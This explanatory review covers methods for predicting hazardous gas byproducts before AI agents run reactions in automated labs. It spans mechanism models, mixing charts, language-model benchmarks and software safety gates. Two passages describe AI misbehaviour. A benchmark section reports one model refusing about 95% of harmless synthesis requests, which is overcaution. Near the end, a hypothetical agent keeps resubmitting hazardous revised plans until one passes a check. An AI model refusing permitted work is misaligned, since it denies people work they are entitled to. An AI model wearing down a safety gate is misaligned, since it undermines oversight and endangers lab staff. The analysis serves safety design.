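One of their tests happened to involve hydrogen cyanide. The group gave FlowER a compound with a weakly acidic hydrogen and a series of bases, to see which bases would remove it. When they wrote lithium cyanide as separate ions, the cyanide took the proton in 2 of 16 runs, compared with 6 of 16 when they wrote the salt as a neutral molecule. Cyanide that picks up a proton becomes hydrogen cyanide, so FlowER can predict this gas. However, the frequency depended on how the salt was written, and checking only the most common outcome could have missed the gas.

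A hazard check would therefore need to look at every outcome and run the model enough times. If an outcome appears in an eighth of runs on average, the chance that 32 runs all miss it is small:

(1 − 0.125)³² ≈ 0.014

For an outcome that appears in 1% of runs, that chance is 72%, and it would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These frequencies describe the model's output, not how much gas a vial would contain.

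Running a model repeatedly can also reveal side products. A 2024 patent recorded two products from one reaction, in a ratio of about 8 to 2. FlowER reached both in ten steps, although its training data had no reactions of that class. The researchers first had to add the acid and water missing from the record.

### How accurate FlowER is

Joung and colleagues compared FlowER with Graph2SMILES, a text-based model that they trained on the same balanced steps. They also trained a second version of Graph2SMILES on SMILES strings with every hydrogen written out:

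| | FlowER | Graph2SMILES | Graph2SMILES with hydrogens written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid structures | about 95% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| All atoms except hydrogen conserved | 100%, by design | 31.4% | 30.1% |
| All atoms and electrons conserved | 100%, by design | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Whole pathway correct, using first choices | 88.8% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The text-based models broke the conservation rules in most predictions, even though every training example obeyed them. Yet both slightly outperformed FlowER on whole pathways. The conservation figures probably include lower-ranked predictions, because a model could hardly get 92% of pathways right if its first choices usually lost atoms. If so, conservation matters most when checking lower-ranked predictions for side products. FlowER overtook both text-based models when second choices also counted.

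Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *Nature* as *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction*. Cao and colleagues quote a pathway accuracy of 88.97% from it, almost the same as in the preprint.

In a smaller test that checked byproducts directly, the group used FlowER to predict the reaction of a carboxylic acid with an amine under six sets of conditions, five of them with different coupling reagents. The model predicted the same amide each time and the right byproducts for each reagent. One reagent was carbonyldiimidazole, which normally gives off carbon dioxide in such couplings. This is encouraging, but six versions of one well-known reaction are too few to estimate an error rate.

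FlowER also learned new reaction classes from very few examples. Its developers withheld 12 classes from training, and the model's accuracy on whole pathways ranged from 0% to over 90% across them. They then trained it on 32 reactions from each class and report that accuracy rose above 80% for 11 of the 12. That count may be slightly too high, because the supplement gives only 45.5% after the extra training for one essential step in the class that turns alcohols into bromides.

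One of the withheld classes was the Staudinger reduction, which turns an azide into an amine and releases nitrogen gas. FlowER never correctly predicted the step in which nitrogen leaves before the extra training, but got it right 96.8% of the time afterwards. The standard predictor that Bradshaw and colleagues tested needed well over a thousand examples to get most Buchwald–Hartwig reactions right. Chemists might therefore be able to train FlowER to predict a newly discovered gas hazard with a few dozen reactions, but they would have to work out the mechanism first.

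### How FlowER could miss a dangerous gas

The mechanisms in FlowER's training data come from about 1,200 expert templates, which the group applied to patent reactions much as it had in 2024. Chemists reviewed the templates, but nobody observed most of the steps in those reactions. The software again kept only the steps that lead to the recorded product. The training data therefore contain many byproducts but few side products, the category that includes the hydrogen cyanide from DIC and Oxyma.

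Of the new reaction classes, FlowER was weakest on transamidation, in which an amine reacts with an amide. The researchers think the model learned to treat this combination as inert because the training data include many mixtures in which amines and amides are present together but don't react. A model trained on the usual mechanism for DIC and Oxyma couplings could likewise learn that the two never release cyanide.

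FlowER can only use the atoms it receives. Moisture turns trimethylsilyl cyanide into hydrogen cyanide, but the model could not predict this unless someone listed water as an ingredient. The input must also include enough molecules of each reagent, because some reactions consume two molecules of the same reagent and a patent record may list only one.

The predicted products may also need chemical interpretation, because some remain as ions when the training data did not consistently include the final neutralisation of acids and bases. A predicted mixture could contain a cyanide or azide ion alongside an acid without containing hydrogen cyanide or hydrazoic acid. Software that searched only for the names of toxic gases would miss the danger, so it should also look for ions that become toxic gases when they pick up a proton.

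FlowER's inputs leave out temperature, concentration and solvent polarity, so it cannot predict how fast a gas will form.

The dataset also covers only a small part of known chemistry, with 252 reaction classes out of the 2,639 that the sorting software can identify. When the group tested FlowER on 22,000 reactions from 2024 patents that this software could not classify, FlowER reached the recorded product for 351, or 1.6%. That figure understates what the model can do, because the search was narrow and some records lacked reagents. Still, an agent exploring new chemistry would often propose unclassified reactions like these. In MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions*, Connor Coley, who led the work, describes FlowER as a proof of concept. According to the article, the data also lack some metals and catalytic reactions.

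None of these tests measures recall for byproducts, the share of the byproducts actually formed that the model predicts. Reference pathways show which byproducts the experts expected, so matching them is weaker evidence than matching gas measured in a vial. Joung and colleagues explained in 2024 that accuracy on impurities is hard to measure because publications and databases rarely report them.

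### What newer models add

Later work suggests that a model does not have to conserve atoms by design to be accurate. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* reports that Chemformer, a text-based model, ranked the correct answer among its top five predictions for 99.38% of FlowER's test set, compared with 99.13% for a large version of FlowER. An earlier version of that paper, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Polar Mechanistic Reaction Prediction*, describes PMechRP, a system that checks whether each of Chemformer's predictions conserves atoms and charge. It replaces any that fail with predictions from a second model that moves electrons explicitly.

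The PMechRP team also checked whether the predicted mechanisms were plausible. Starting from the reactants of 350 textbook problems, the system reached the correct product in 297. This test was easier than real forecasting because the search was given the target product and stopped when it reached it. Chemists then judged the first successful pathway for each of the 297 problems and found only 160 (54%) plausible. The share fell from 82% for one-step pathways to 18% for six-step ones. An implausible pathway may pass through the wrong intermediates even if it ends in the right product, so it is poor evidence about whether a toxic intermediate forms.

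Writing templates for every reaction class is slow, and some newer models don't need them. MAELLE, the model in *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*, learns from reactants and products alone and infers a short set of electron moves between them. It can therefore train on far more kinds of reaction, but its predictions are less detailed. Over 64 runs per reaction, MAELLE found 99.6% of the new bonds that survive into the product but only 29.6% of the bonds that form and break again along the way, which a check for toxic intermediates would need.

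MAELLE also conserves only atoms heavier than hydrogen. It treats hydrogens as attachments to other atoms, so it seems to have no way to represent hydrogen gas, which has no other atoms.

The same paper tried to assess side products without laboratory data by using a language model to classify each prediction as plausible or implausible. In a sample of 5,000 reactions, MAELLE's first answer matched the recorded product 60.3% of the time, while the language model classified 80.7% of first answers as plausible. The difference suggests that some "wrong" answers were realistic side products. But the language model also classified about 19% of the recorded products as implausible, so its results are only a rough guide.

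*DeepMech* is more accurate on the chemistry it covers. It predicted the entire mechanism correctly for 95.9% of test reactions from the 67 reaction classes in its dataset. It also predicted triphenylphosphine oxide as a byproduct of the Appel reaction, and a side product formed when the less reactive of two amine groups attacked. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't report how many byproducts the model misses. A separate classifier determines when a mixture has finished reacting. If it ends the prediction too early, the model could miss a later step that releases a gas.

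Cao and colleagues designed BOOKKEEPER, released in November 2026, to be faster than FlowER. It predicts a step more than 100 times as fast, which would make hundreds of runs per mixture practical. It treats each electron as a separate item and moves one at a time, so it conserves atoms and electrons without rounding. On FlowER's full test set, it was slightly better at single steps (90.7% against 88.5%) and slightly worse at whole pathways (88.5% against 89.0%).

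The group also let the models run to a final product and ranked the results, using a test set with more large reactions than usual. The recorded product came first for 59.9% of reactions with BOOKKEEPER and 42.7% with FlowER. It was among the first ten for 90.1% and 95.3%, respectively. A check of all ten outcomes would therefore usually include the recorded product, but the other nine could raise many false alarms.

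BOOKKEEPER's accuracy falls only slightly when leftover ingredients are present, which matters because chemists often use more of a reagent than the reaction needs. Adding four extra copies of a reagent or solvent that takes no part in the step lowered the share of steps it predicted correctly by 2.6 percentage points, to 84.3%.

They also paired 387 sets of starting materials with 315 sets of reagents, making 121,905 combinations. The model predicted a reaction in 8.7% of them, including 479 reactions that matched none of FlowER's templates. Nobody has yet tested those 479 in a laboratory. A similar screen could cover every pair of reagents an agent may use, including DIC with Oxyma.

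Another type of model could help a chemist check a suspected byproduct. *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES* (2025) describes language models that take both the reactants and a product and search for electron moves that connect them. The models can't create atoms, so the starting mixture must contain every atom in the product. A chemist could enter hydrogen cyanide as the product and see whether the model finds a route to it. The paper does not test this use, and because the search assumes that the product forms, it may find an unrealistic route.

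Researchers have also started to adapt FlowER to other fields. *EZSolver*, for example, retrains it to predict how enzymes work.

### Searching for reactions with quantum chemistry

Every model described so far learns from examples of reactions. Some automated quantum chemistry searches need no examples, because they calculate the energy of each arrangement of atoms. *Flow matching for reaction pathway generation* describes three main approaches. Some programs list every molecule that a single change could produce, then look for a pathway to each one. Others search for transition states, the high-energy arrangements that atoms pass through during a step, and trace where each one leads. A third approach builds a network of reactions from known rules, so it depends on what chemists already know.

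The approaches that do not rely on rules could find a gas that is not in any record. Unlike FlowER, they also estimate energy barriers, which show whether a step is likely at a given temperature.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Even a moderately sized network can contain thousands of elementary steps, and each one requires many calculations. According to Joung and colleagues, datasets built this way mostly cover molecules with no more than seven or ten non-hydrogen atoms. DIC and Oxyma together have 19 non-hydrogen atoms, not counting those in the amino acid, the amine or the solvent. Gui and colleagues avoided a full search because they already knew which reaction to study.

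Combining the two methods reduces the computation needed. For the patent reaction with two products, the FlowER group calculated the energies of the states along each predicted pathway. The results favoured the patent's major product. This comparison requires every state to contain the same atoms, so it can't be used on a pathway that loses atoms.

The conference paper *Flow Matching for Reaction Pathway Generation* describes MolGEN, a model that predicts both products and transition states. It generates each candidate in under a second, so a program can explore a reaction network without repeated quantum-chemical searches for transition states. A laboratory could then reserve quantum-chemical calculations for predicted steps that release a dangerous gas. But any gas-releasing step that the model failed to predict would go unchecked.

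## Do mixing charts and language models recognise the hazard?

Mixing charts flag many well-known gas hazards, but they raise many false alarms and can miss reactions that involve a catalyst or three ingredients. Language models can read a molecule's structure accurately, but in a 2026 test the best of eight models named the right byproduct only about a third of the time.

A mixing chart is a table of what can happen when two kinds of chemical are mixed. Looking up a pair takes almost no computation, so software could check every pair of ingredients in every plan an agent writes.

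### How a mixing chart works

One of the best-known charts is the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, the free program that predicted hydrogen when the CSB entered "siloxane" and "KOH". *Development History* (2024), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), traces it to a 1980 manual that California's health department prepared for the EPA. The manual sorted about 1,650 substances into 41 groups. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) turned the manual's chart into software and added more groups and chemicals. CAMEO Chemicals, a database for planning and responding to chemical emergencies, has the same function.

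Both tools assign each chemical to one or more reactive groups, which are categories of chemicals that react in similar ways. They then look up every pair of groups and list the possible hazards. *CRW 2.0*, Johnson and Farr's description of the second version of the Worksheet, explains that it uses groups because checking individual chemicals would take up to 18 million entries for a database of 6,000, and many of those pairs have no published data.

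NOAA (2013) gives the example of an accident at a storage site for the paper industry, in which sodium hydrosulfide and hydrochloric acid leak from damaged tanks and mix. The first is an inorganic sulfide and the second a strong acid. For this combination, the Worksheet warns of hydrogen sulfide, a toxic and highly flammable gas:

NaHS + HCl → NaCl + H₂S

The software reports known reactions between members of the two groups rather than working out this equation, so it can also warn about an acid and a sulfide even if nobody has recorded that pair reacting.

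This approach avoids a major weakness of the prediction models, which learn from patent records that leave out byproducts. Johnson and Farr's main source was *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, which collects reports of dangerous reactions and accidents, and people who write such reports have a reason to mention the gas. The Worksheet's statements also distinguish between kinds of gas, since one that is harmless to breathe may still burst a vial. According to AIChE's *CRW Overview* (2024), the Worksheet names the gases a mixture could produce and cites the literature behind the prediction.

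### Hazards that the charts miss

The Worksheet considers only two chemicals at a time. Quigley, Simmons and colleagues criticise such tools in *Use and Misuse of Chemical Reactivity Spreadsheets*, giving the example of glycerine with nitric and sulfuric acid. NOAA's chart listed heat and gas as hazards of mixing glycerine with either acid alone, which suggests that a vented container would be safe. But all three together can form nitroglycerine, which can explode even in a well-vented container.

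The charts do not cover catalysts either, according to NOAA's *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet* fact sheet. The lookup for AB Specialty succeeded because the catalyst, potassium hydroxide, was one of the two chemicals the investigators entered. The charts are less likely to reveal carbon monoxide that forms only when a metal catalyst is present.

The Worksheet also does not check whether a reaction's products will react further. Quigley and colleagues note that a chart may list no hazard for calcium carbide with copper. But moisture in the air turns the carbide into acetylene, which can react with copper to form an explosive. An agent could partly close this gap by adding each predicted product to the list and looking up the pairs again.

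Talpade, Ghanekar and colleagues (2021) describe a planning tool called RHEACT in *Promoting a Safe Laboratory Environment Using the Reactive Hazard Evaluation and Analysis Compilation Tool*. It automatically queries CAMEO and returns a chart for every pair of components, including up to four products. But the researcher has to enter those products, so the chart would omit a gas the researcher didn't expect.

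The charts would probably have missed the hydrogen cyanide from DIC and Oxyma too. Johnson and Farr mostly chose molecules with a single reactive feature to represent each group, and they acknowledge that the Worksheet may overlook reactions specific to molecules with several. Oxyma has several, and editors had no published report of its reaction with DIC to draw on before 2019. The latest version of the Worksheet listed in AIChE's history dates from June 2019.

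Assigning a chemical to the wrong group can also hide a well-known hazard. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2* reports that the developers moved 17 chemicals from the mild reducing agent group to the strong one, because the old assignment had kept the software from predicting some known hazards. If a chemical is missing from the database, the user has to choose its groups. This would happen often in drug discovery, where agents work with many unusual starting materials. Software could assign the groups by searching each structure for features such as an Si–H bond, but someone would have to test those rules.

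The Worksheet also takes no account of amounts, so it cannot show whether a vial will burst. For that, an agent would have to combine the gas named by the chart with a balanced equation and the gas law. Temperature is another limit, because Johnson and Farr based the hazard entries on reactions below about 100 °C. RHEACT helps here by estimating how much a mixture would warm up if no heat escaped:

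ΔT = −ΔH / C

Here ΔH is the heat of reaction per gram of mixture, which is negative when the reaction gives off heat, and C is the heat needed to warm one gram by 1 °C. If a mixture releases 50 calories per gram and C is 0.5, the temperature rises by 100 °C. A mixture that started at room temperature would end up hotter than the reactions the chart is based on. But the researcher has to supply the heat of reaction, which may be unknown for a new reaction.

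### False alarms and missing error rates

Johnson and Farr acknowledge that the Worksheet has a high false-positive rate. They usually needed only two documented reactions to mark two whole groups as incompatible, even if many members of those groups can be mixed safely. A warning is also less informative for a planned synthesis than for a chemical spill, because chemists choose ingredients that react with each other.

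Quigley and colleagues found that NOAA's chart overstated some hazards and missed others. It listed fire as a possible result of mixing hydrochloric acid with calcium hydroxide, although nothing in that mixture can burn. For sulfuric acid with hydrofluoric acid, it listed only heat, although the mixture gives off toxic hydrogen fluoride gas. Their critique is about two decades old, and later versions of the chart may have corrected these entries.

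The number of warnings could be a problem for an agent. In the version that Johnson and Farr describe, the 43 groups form 903 pairs, and 540 of these (about 60%) had at least one listed hazard. A vial with five ingredients contains ten pairs, so if the ingredients were spread evenly across the groups, the agent would receive about six warnings per vial.

Counting only gas warnings would reduce the number. AIChE says the developers reviewed the gas predictions for 456 pairs of groups in version 4, and NOAA says there were 68 groups after that update, which form 2,278 pairs. If the 456 include every pair with a gas warning, about a fifth of all pairs have one. A vial of five ingredients contains ten pairs, so it would get about two warnings. A chemist could check two warnings for one vial, but not for thousands of different mixtures a week.

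The references can help rule out false alarms, because they show which chemicals reacted and often under what conditions. But only 297 of the 540 hazardous pairs (55%) had any references in the version that Johnson and Farr describe. Coverage was especially poor for cyanides and chlorosilanes, both of which can release dangerous gases.

Nobody seems to have published a false-negative or false-positive rate for the Worksheet or CAMEO Chemicals. Quigley and colleagues describe individual mistakes without measuring how common they are. *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility* reports more than 200,000 downloads in three years, but downloads don't measure accuracy. Researchers could run the charts on the hazardous reactions that Kim and colleagues collected in 2021 and compare the results directly with those of the best classifiers, which missed 9%.

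### Can language models predict whether a reaction will work?

A language model can take in a whole plan at once, including every ingredient, the solvent and the temperature, so it could consider combinations that a chart of pairs leaves out. One way to test its chemical judgement is to ask about unpublished experimental results, because it cannot have memorised them.

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, August 2026), from the automated-chemistry company Onepot AI, tested language models on reactions run in the company's laboratory. For each of eight reaction classes, it included 40 reactions that had worked and 40 that had failed. Each model received the reactants, the intended product and the conditions, and had to predict whether the reaction had succeeded. Guessing would score 50%.

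For comparison, the group trained a logistic regression on the company's own data. This is a simple statistical formula that gives each feature of a reaction a weight and adds up the weights to estimate the chance of success. It beat all twelve language models in seven of the eight classes:

| Reaction class | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Amide coupling | 81% | 74% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
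| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling | 68% | 70% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 68% | 60% (Claude Fable 5) |
| N-alkylation | 76% | 72% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Suzuki coupling | 73% | 56% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Thiourea synthesis | 79% | 74% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Urea synthesis | 84% | 71% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Van Leusen reaction | 76% | 74% (Claude Opus 5) |

The one win for a language model came down to one or two reactions out of 80, so it could easily be chance. The table also flatters the language models, because it picks the best of many results for each class. Their averages over all eight classes were lower:

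| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 52% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The logistic regression averaged 76%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the group ran only at low effort, averaged 59% and 58%. The other four models scored between 50% and 53%. Raising effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, brought no clear improvement.

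The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the logistic regression was trained on the same laboratory's results while the language models had to answer without any examples. The result is therefore better evidence that a laboratory's own data is valuable than that language models are generally weak at chemical reasoning. Similarly, if a laboratory measured the gases its reactions gave off, even a simple formula fitted to those measurements might give useful warnings.

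Misreading the molecules does not explain the low scores. In another part of the benchmark, the models answered questions about a molecule's weight, rings and other features without software. Claude Fable 5 averaged 96% at high effort, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. But no model did significantly better than chance when choosing between two catalysts for the same Suzuki coupling.

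Most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often. A model that predicted success every time would score exactly 50%, as all three GPT models did on Suzuki couplings at every level of effort. Overpredicting success could matter for safety, because unused reagents from a failed reaction may react with whatever the robot adds next.

GPT-5.5 also did no better than chance on the Chan–Lam coupling, scoring between 49% and 54%. Yet an earlier model, GPT-5.4, helped raise the yield of the same reaction in OpenAI's project. The laboratory in that project measured thousands of results, so bad predictions were corrected and did little harm. Measurements can't correct an agent's mistake about a gas if no instrument detects it.

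*onepot-Bench 0* covers only whether the wanted product formed, so a model could answer every question correctly without being able to name a byproduct. The benchmark also did not include Gemini 4 Argon, the model behind the nitrogen-removing reaction, and newer models may score higher.

The benchmark also tested whether models refuse to plan the synthesis of dangerous molecules. Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of requests for harmless molecules written as SMILES, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. An agent's software should therefore not treat a refusal as a hazard warning, or an answer as a sign that the reaction is safe.

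### Can language models name byproducts and intermediates?

*From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested byproduct prediction in eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models named the right byproduct in 22.5% to 35.5% of cases and the right major product in 15.5% to 70%. The narrower range for byproducts suggests that skill at predicting major products does not carry over well to byproducts.

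Even the best model missed nearly two-thirds of the byproducts. That figure covers byproducts in general, not just hazardous ones, and a model may do better on well-known hazards, such as mixing cyanide with acid, than on the average byproduct.

The group also checked the reasoning behind the answers. In one case, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product but got the reaction type wrong. A safety rule that used the reaction type to look up likely gases could then return the wrong ones.

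Predicting an intermediate also requires knowing the reaction's mechanism. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a difficult test of this, FukuyamaBench, with 319 reactions from a Japanese workbook. They are divided into fundamental problems, graduate-level problems and problems from research laboratories, and every step in the reference answers conserves atoms and electrons. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched the entire pathway for 22.3% of the fundamental problems, and the models largely failed on the harder sets.

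The atom-tracking model FlowER matched only 5.1% of the fundamental problems, compared with 88.8% of pathways on its own test set. This is partly because the workbook covers chemistry that is rare in patents. Pericyclic reactions, in which several bonds change at once around a ring, make up less than 0.1% of FlowER's data.

Gemini's lead over FlowER is encouraging, though the test may slightly favour Gemini. Gemini wrote out the benchmark's mechanisms, which experts then corrected. The workbook is also a published classic, so Gemini's training data could include parts of it.

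But matching an entire pathway is a strict standard. One version of the language model Dang and colleagues trained got 59% of the key intermediates right, but often failed to match whole pathways because it wrote too many steps. A partly correct pathway could still reveal a toxic intermediate.

The benchmark's scoring also merges steps that only move protons, unless the acidity of the mixture changes. This makes sense for testing a student's understanding of a mechanism, but it matters for gases because proton transfer turns cyanide into hydrogen cyanide and azide into hydrazoic acid. A model could score well without getting that step right.

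Xu and Zhang (2025) tested models on *oMeBench*, which contains more than 10,000 mechanism steps, and found similar weaknesses. The models showed promising chemical intuition but struggled to stay correct and consistent over several steps. Such errors are a particular concern when a gas forms late, during the quench or workup.

No comparable byproduct or mechanism scores seem to exist for the newest models. Language models have improved quickly, so these test results show what they could do as of mid-2026, and current agents may do better.

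### What laboratory-safety tests add

A robot's operator would ask what could go wrong, and tests of laboratory safety come closer to that question. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) includes 1,512 questions in which a model has to predict the outcome of a specific unsafe action. These are the right kind of questions for gas hazards, but each one already identifies the unsafe action, whereas an agent planning a reaction would first have to notice that something was unsafe.

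*ChEmREF* (2025) covers emergencies involving 1,035 hazardous chemicals. The best model correctly answered 63.9% of multiple-choice questions from safety and certification exams, and scored 52.7% on recommending how to respond to an incident. The paper gives no separate score for gas release, and it deals with known chemicals that have already escaped.

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested models on images from a laboratory robot's cameras in *LABSHIELD*. The 164 tasks take place at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and some of the reasoning concerns incompatible reagents. When the models described the hazards in their own words, GPT-5.2 found 60.8% of the hazard types in the reference answers, while people found 89.6%. Only about a quarter of the hazards it listed were correct. These figures cover all kinds of laboratory hazard, so the rate for chemical reactions could be quite different.

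GPT-5.2 did much better on multiple-choice questions, answering 91.5% of those that tested reasoning correctly. The two sets of questions are not identical, but the gap suggests that a model can often recognise a hazard it would not have mentioned unprompted. A laboratory might therefore get better answers by asking about each dangerous gas by name than by asking whether a plan is safe. A mixing chart could supply the names, and the model could then judge which warnings apply to the actual mixture. Nobody seems to have measured how well this combination works, and it would still depend on the chart to identify any gas the laboratory had not thought to ask about.

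## How can a reaction be checked before it runs, and what protects the laboratory if the check fails?

Most published safety checks for chemistry agents look up individual molecules or protect the equipment. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a check stopped an agent's reaction because of the gas it would produce. A laboratory could assemble such a check from existing tools, but would also need equipment that limits the harm when the check is wrong.

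### What existing agent systems check

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early chemistry agent, based on GPT-4, with three safety tools. The first compares a molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and the agent stops if there is a match. The second searches PubChem, a public chemical database, for an official "Explosive" rating. The third summarises a molecule's safety information, and GPT-4 may fill any gaps as long as it marks them. The software runs the first two automatically whenever a user asks for a synthesis, which is safer than letting the agent decide whether to run them.

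These automatic checks apply to the molecule the user wants to make. ChemCrow also had a reaction predictor based on the Molecular Transformer, but it would rarely have predicted byproducts, and the paper describes no rule for sending predicted byproducts to the safety tools. ChemCrow asked the user for permission before starting the robot, so a person had to recognise any dangerous byproduct.

*Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes two other early systems. CLAIRify restricts the order of synthesis steps, and SciGuard is a risk-control agent with its own safety benchmark. More recent tools also list hazard lookups separately from reaction prediction. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* presents an agent that predicts reaction outcomes and calculates their thermodynamics, and can also check official hazard classifications for safety work. OSU NLP Group's *Safety Check* documents a tool that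 other agents can call, and its example input is a single molecule, ethanol.

In Google's VERID, every set of commands must pass a simulation on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the workbench, before the robot moves (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*). The simulation's rules include chemical compatibility, so it should reject ingredients that could react dangerously. In the tests, it caught a mechanical error, an attempt to lower eight pipette tips spanning 72.0 mm into a trough 71.2 mm long. But the experiments used only food dyes and water, so they could not test the chemical rule.

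*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a similar gate with more mathematics. The agent submits a request, the software reserves the equipment, and a simulation predicts what will happen. The hardware moves only if the whole predicted course stays within fixed limits. The framework writes each limit as a function h that is positive when conditions are safe and zero at the boundary. For pressure, h could be the maximum allowed pressure minus the current one:

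h = p_max − p

A control barrier function then limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. In its simplest form, h may not shrink faster than a constant γ times h, so the pressure has to rise more slowly as it nears the maximum:

rate of pressure rise ≤ γ(p_max − p)

If the maximum is 3 bar and γ is 0.1 per minute, the pressure may rise by 0.2 bar a minute at 1 bar, but by only 0.02 bar a minute at 2.8 bar. If the agent's command would break the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. This could work well when a pump is adding a reagent slowly, because the controller can slow the pump. It would do little for a sealed vial in which everything is already mixed.

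In the main chemical example in *Safe-SDL*, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, the software blocks the step, and the agent changes its plan to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but leaves results from real deployments to future versions. The simulation would also need data on how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly. For new reactions, the paper recommends cautious assumptions until someone has measured these.

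*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proposes a gate that monitors temperature, the robot's contact force and its distance from glassware. The gate stays active during long waits, when a gas could be building up, and blocks further actions if sensor readings are invalid or out of date. The specification does not cover pressure or chemical hazards, which the paper leaves to separate controls and human approval. The group has built the basic control software but has not yet reported safety statistics.

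*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) reports the most thorough test on a real instrument. During a screen of oxidants, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests for reasons that included a full queue, a sample already waiting and an instrument in use. The paper describes its checks as "operational rather than chemical", so they would not have stopped a hazardous experiment. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the plate.

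That paper suggests adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in a June 2026 preprint. It could assess the hazards before people approve the limits of a campaign, while changing a reagent is still easy. The November experiments did not include the agent, so they don't show how many hazards it would catch.

### A check on products, in order

One procedure can combine the tools from earlier sections. Suppose an agent plans to use acid to remove a Boc group, a temporary protecting group, from 0.05 mmol of an amine in a closed vial with 1 mL of headspace.

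The software first balances the equation. A standard predictor returns the unprotected amine, and subtracting it from the starting material leaves five carbons, eight hydrogens and two oxygens. Carbon dioxide and isobutene, a flammable gas, account for all of them:

C₅H₈O₂ = CO₂ + C₄H₈ (in atoms)

Next, the software gathers possible products from several sources, such as an equation-completing model, repeated runs of an atom-tracking model, and a mixing chart. It should keep every plausible answer, because a majority vote could discard a correct warning that came from only one source. It should also look for side products by running the models on smaller groups of ingredients, including whatever the robot will add during the quench and cleaning.

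The third step is to look up the hazards. A lookup like ChemCrow's is useful here because it now receives the possible products as well as the target. The software should also flag cyanide and azide ions, in case they pick up a proton. In the example, the lookup would return a pressure hazard for carbon dioxide and a fire hazard for isobutene.

The fourth step is to calculate the worst case. Each molecule of starting material can release two molecules of gas, for a total of 0.1 mmol. By the gas law, this would add about 2.4 atm at 25 °C, which is too much for unrated glass but not quite enough to open a 3 bar relief cap. For a toxic gas, the software would also calculate the concentration in the enclosure if every vial on the plate released its gas at once.

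The worst case should allow for dispensing errors. Delley and colleagues traced a faulty measurement to concentrated dye that had stuck to the inside of the pipette tips. The dye added 4.9 microlitres to a planned 12, or about 41%. The same percentage excess of the Boc compound would raise the added pressure to about 3.4 atm, enough to open the relief cap. The digital twin had not predicted this error, so a calculation based on its recorded volumes would also have been wrong.

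The fifth step is to measure how unfamiliar the reaction is, for example by its distance from the nearest reactions in the training data. The comparison should include reagents and solvents. Boc removal is familiar, so the software can give the predictions more weight.

The software can then choose among three outcomes:

- It runs the reaction as planned if the methods agree, the chemistry is familiar and the worst case is well within the limits of the vial and the ventilation.
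- It restricts the reaction to a small vented trial if the products are uncertain but the trial could safely contain the worst case. The Boc removal would also get a vented vial, because its worst case is too close to the cap's limit.
- It refers the reaction to a chemist if a toxic gas could exceed its exposure limit, if an explosive could form, or if a predictor returns an invalid structure.

The laboratory's software should enforce these outcomes, and the agent should not be able to change the limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a researcher asked for a higher limit on measurements after the campaign had started. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database and bypassed the approval step. That change was harmless, but a pressure limit would need better protection.

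Agents that may revise a rejected plan create another problem. Suppose that a check misses 9% of hazardous plans, and an agent keeps submitting new versions that are still hazardous. If each version has an independent 9% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

Many revisions would remove the hazard, as slower addition does in the *Safe-SDL* example, so banning revisions would be excessive. Sending a plan to a chemist after two or three refusals would reduce the risk with little extra effort.

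### Why several checks help less than expected

Adding a second check seems like an easy way to catch more hazards. In the 2021 KAIST test, the retrained Molecular Transformer missed about 66% of the recorded hazards and the best classifiers missed about 9%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6%:

0.66 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06

But both models were trained on the same hazard data, so they probably miss many of the same hazards. In the worst case, the Molecular Transformer would miss every hazard that the classifiers miss, so adding it would not help. Of 1,000 hazardous reactions, 90 would then pass both checks, compared with 59 if the misses were independent.

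It takes surprisingly little correlation to remove the benefit. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the share that both checks miss is:

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With these miss rates, an r of only 0.23 raises the result back to 9%. A second check also adds false alarms, whether or not it catches more hazards. If the two models' false alarms were independent, together they would flag about 4.5% of harmless reactions, roughly twice as many as either alone.

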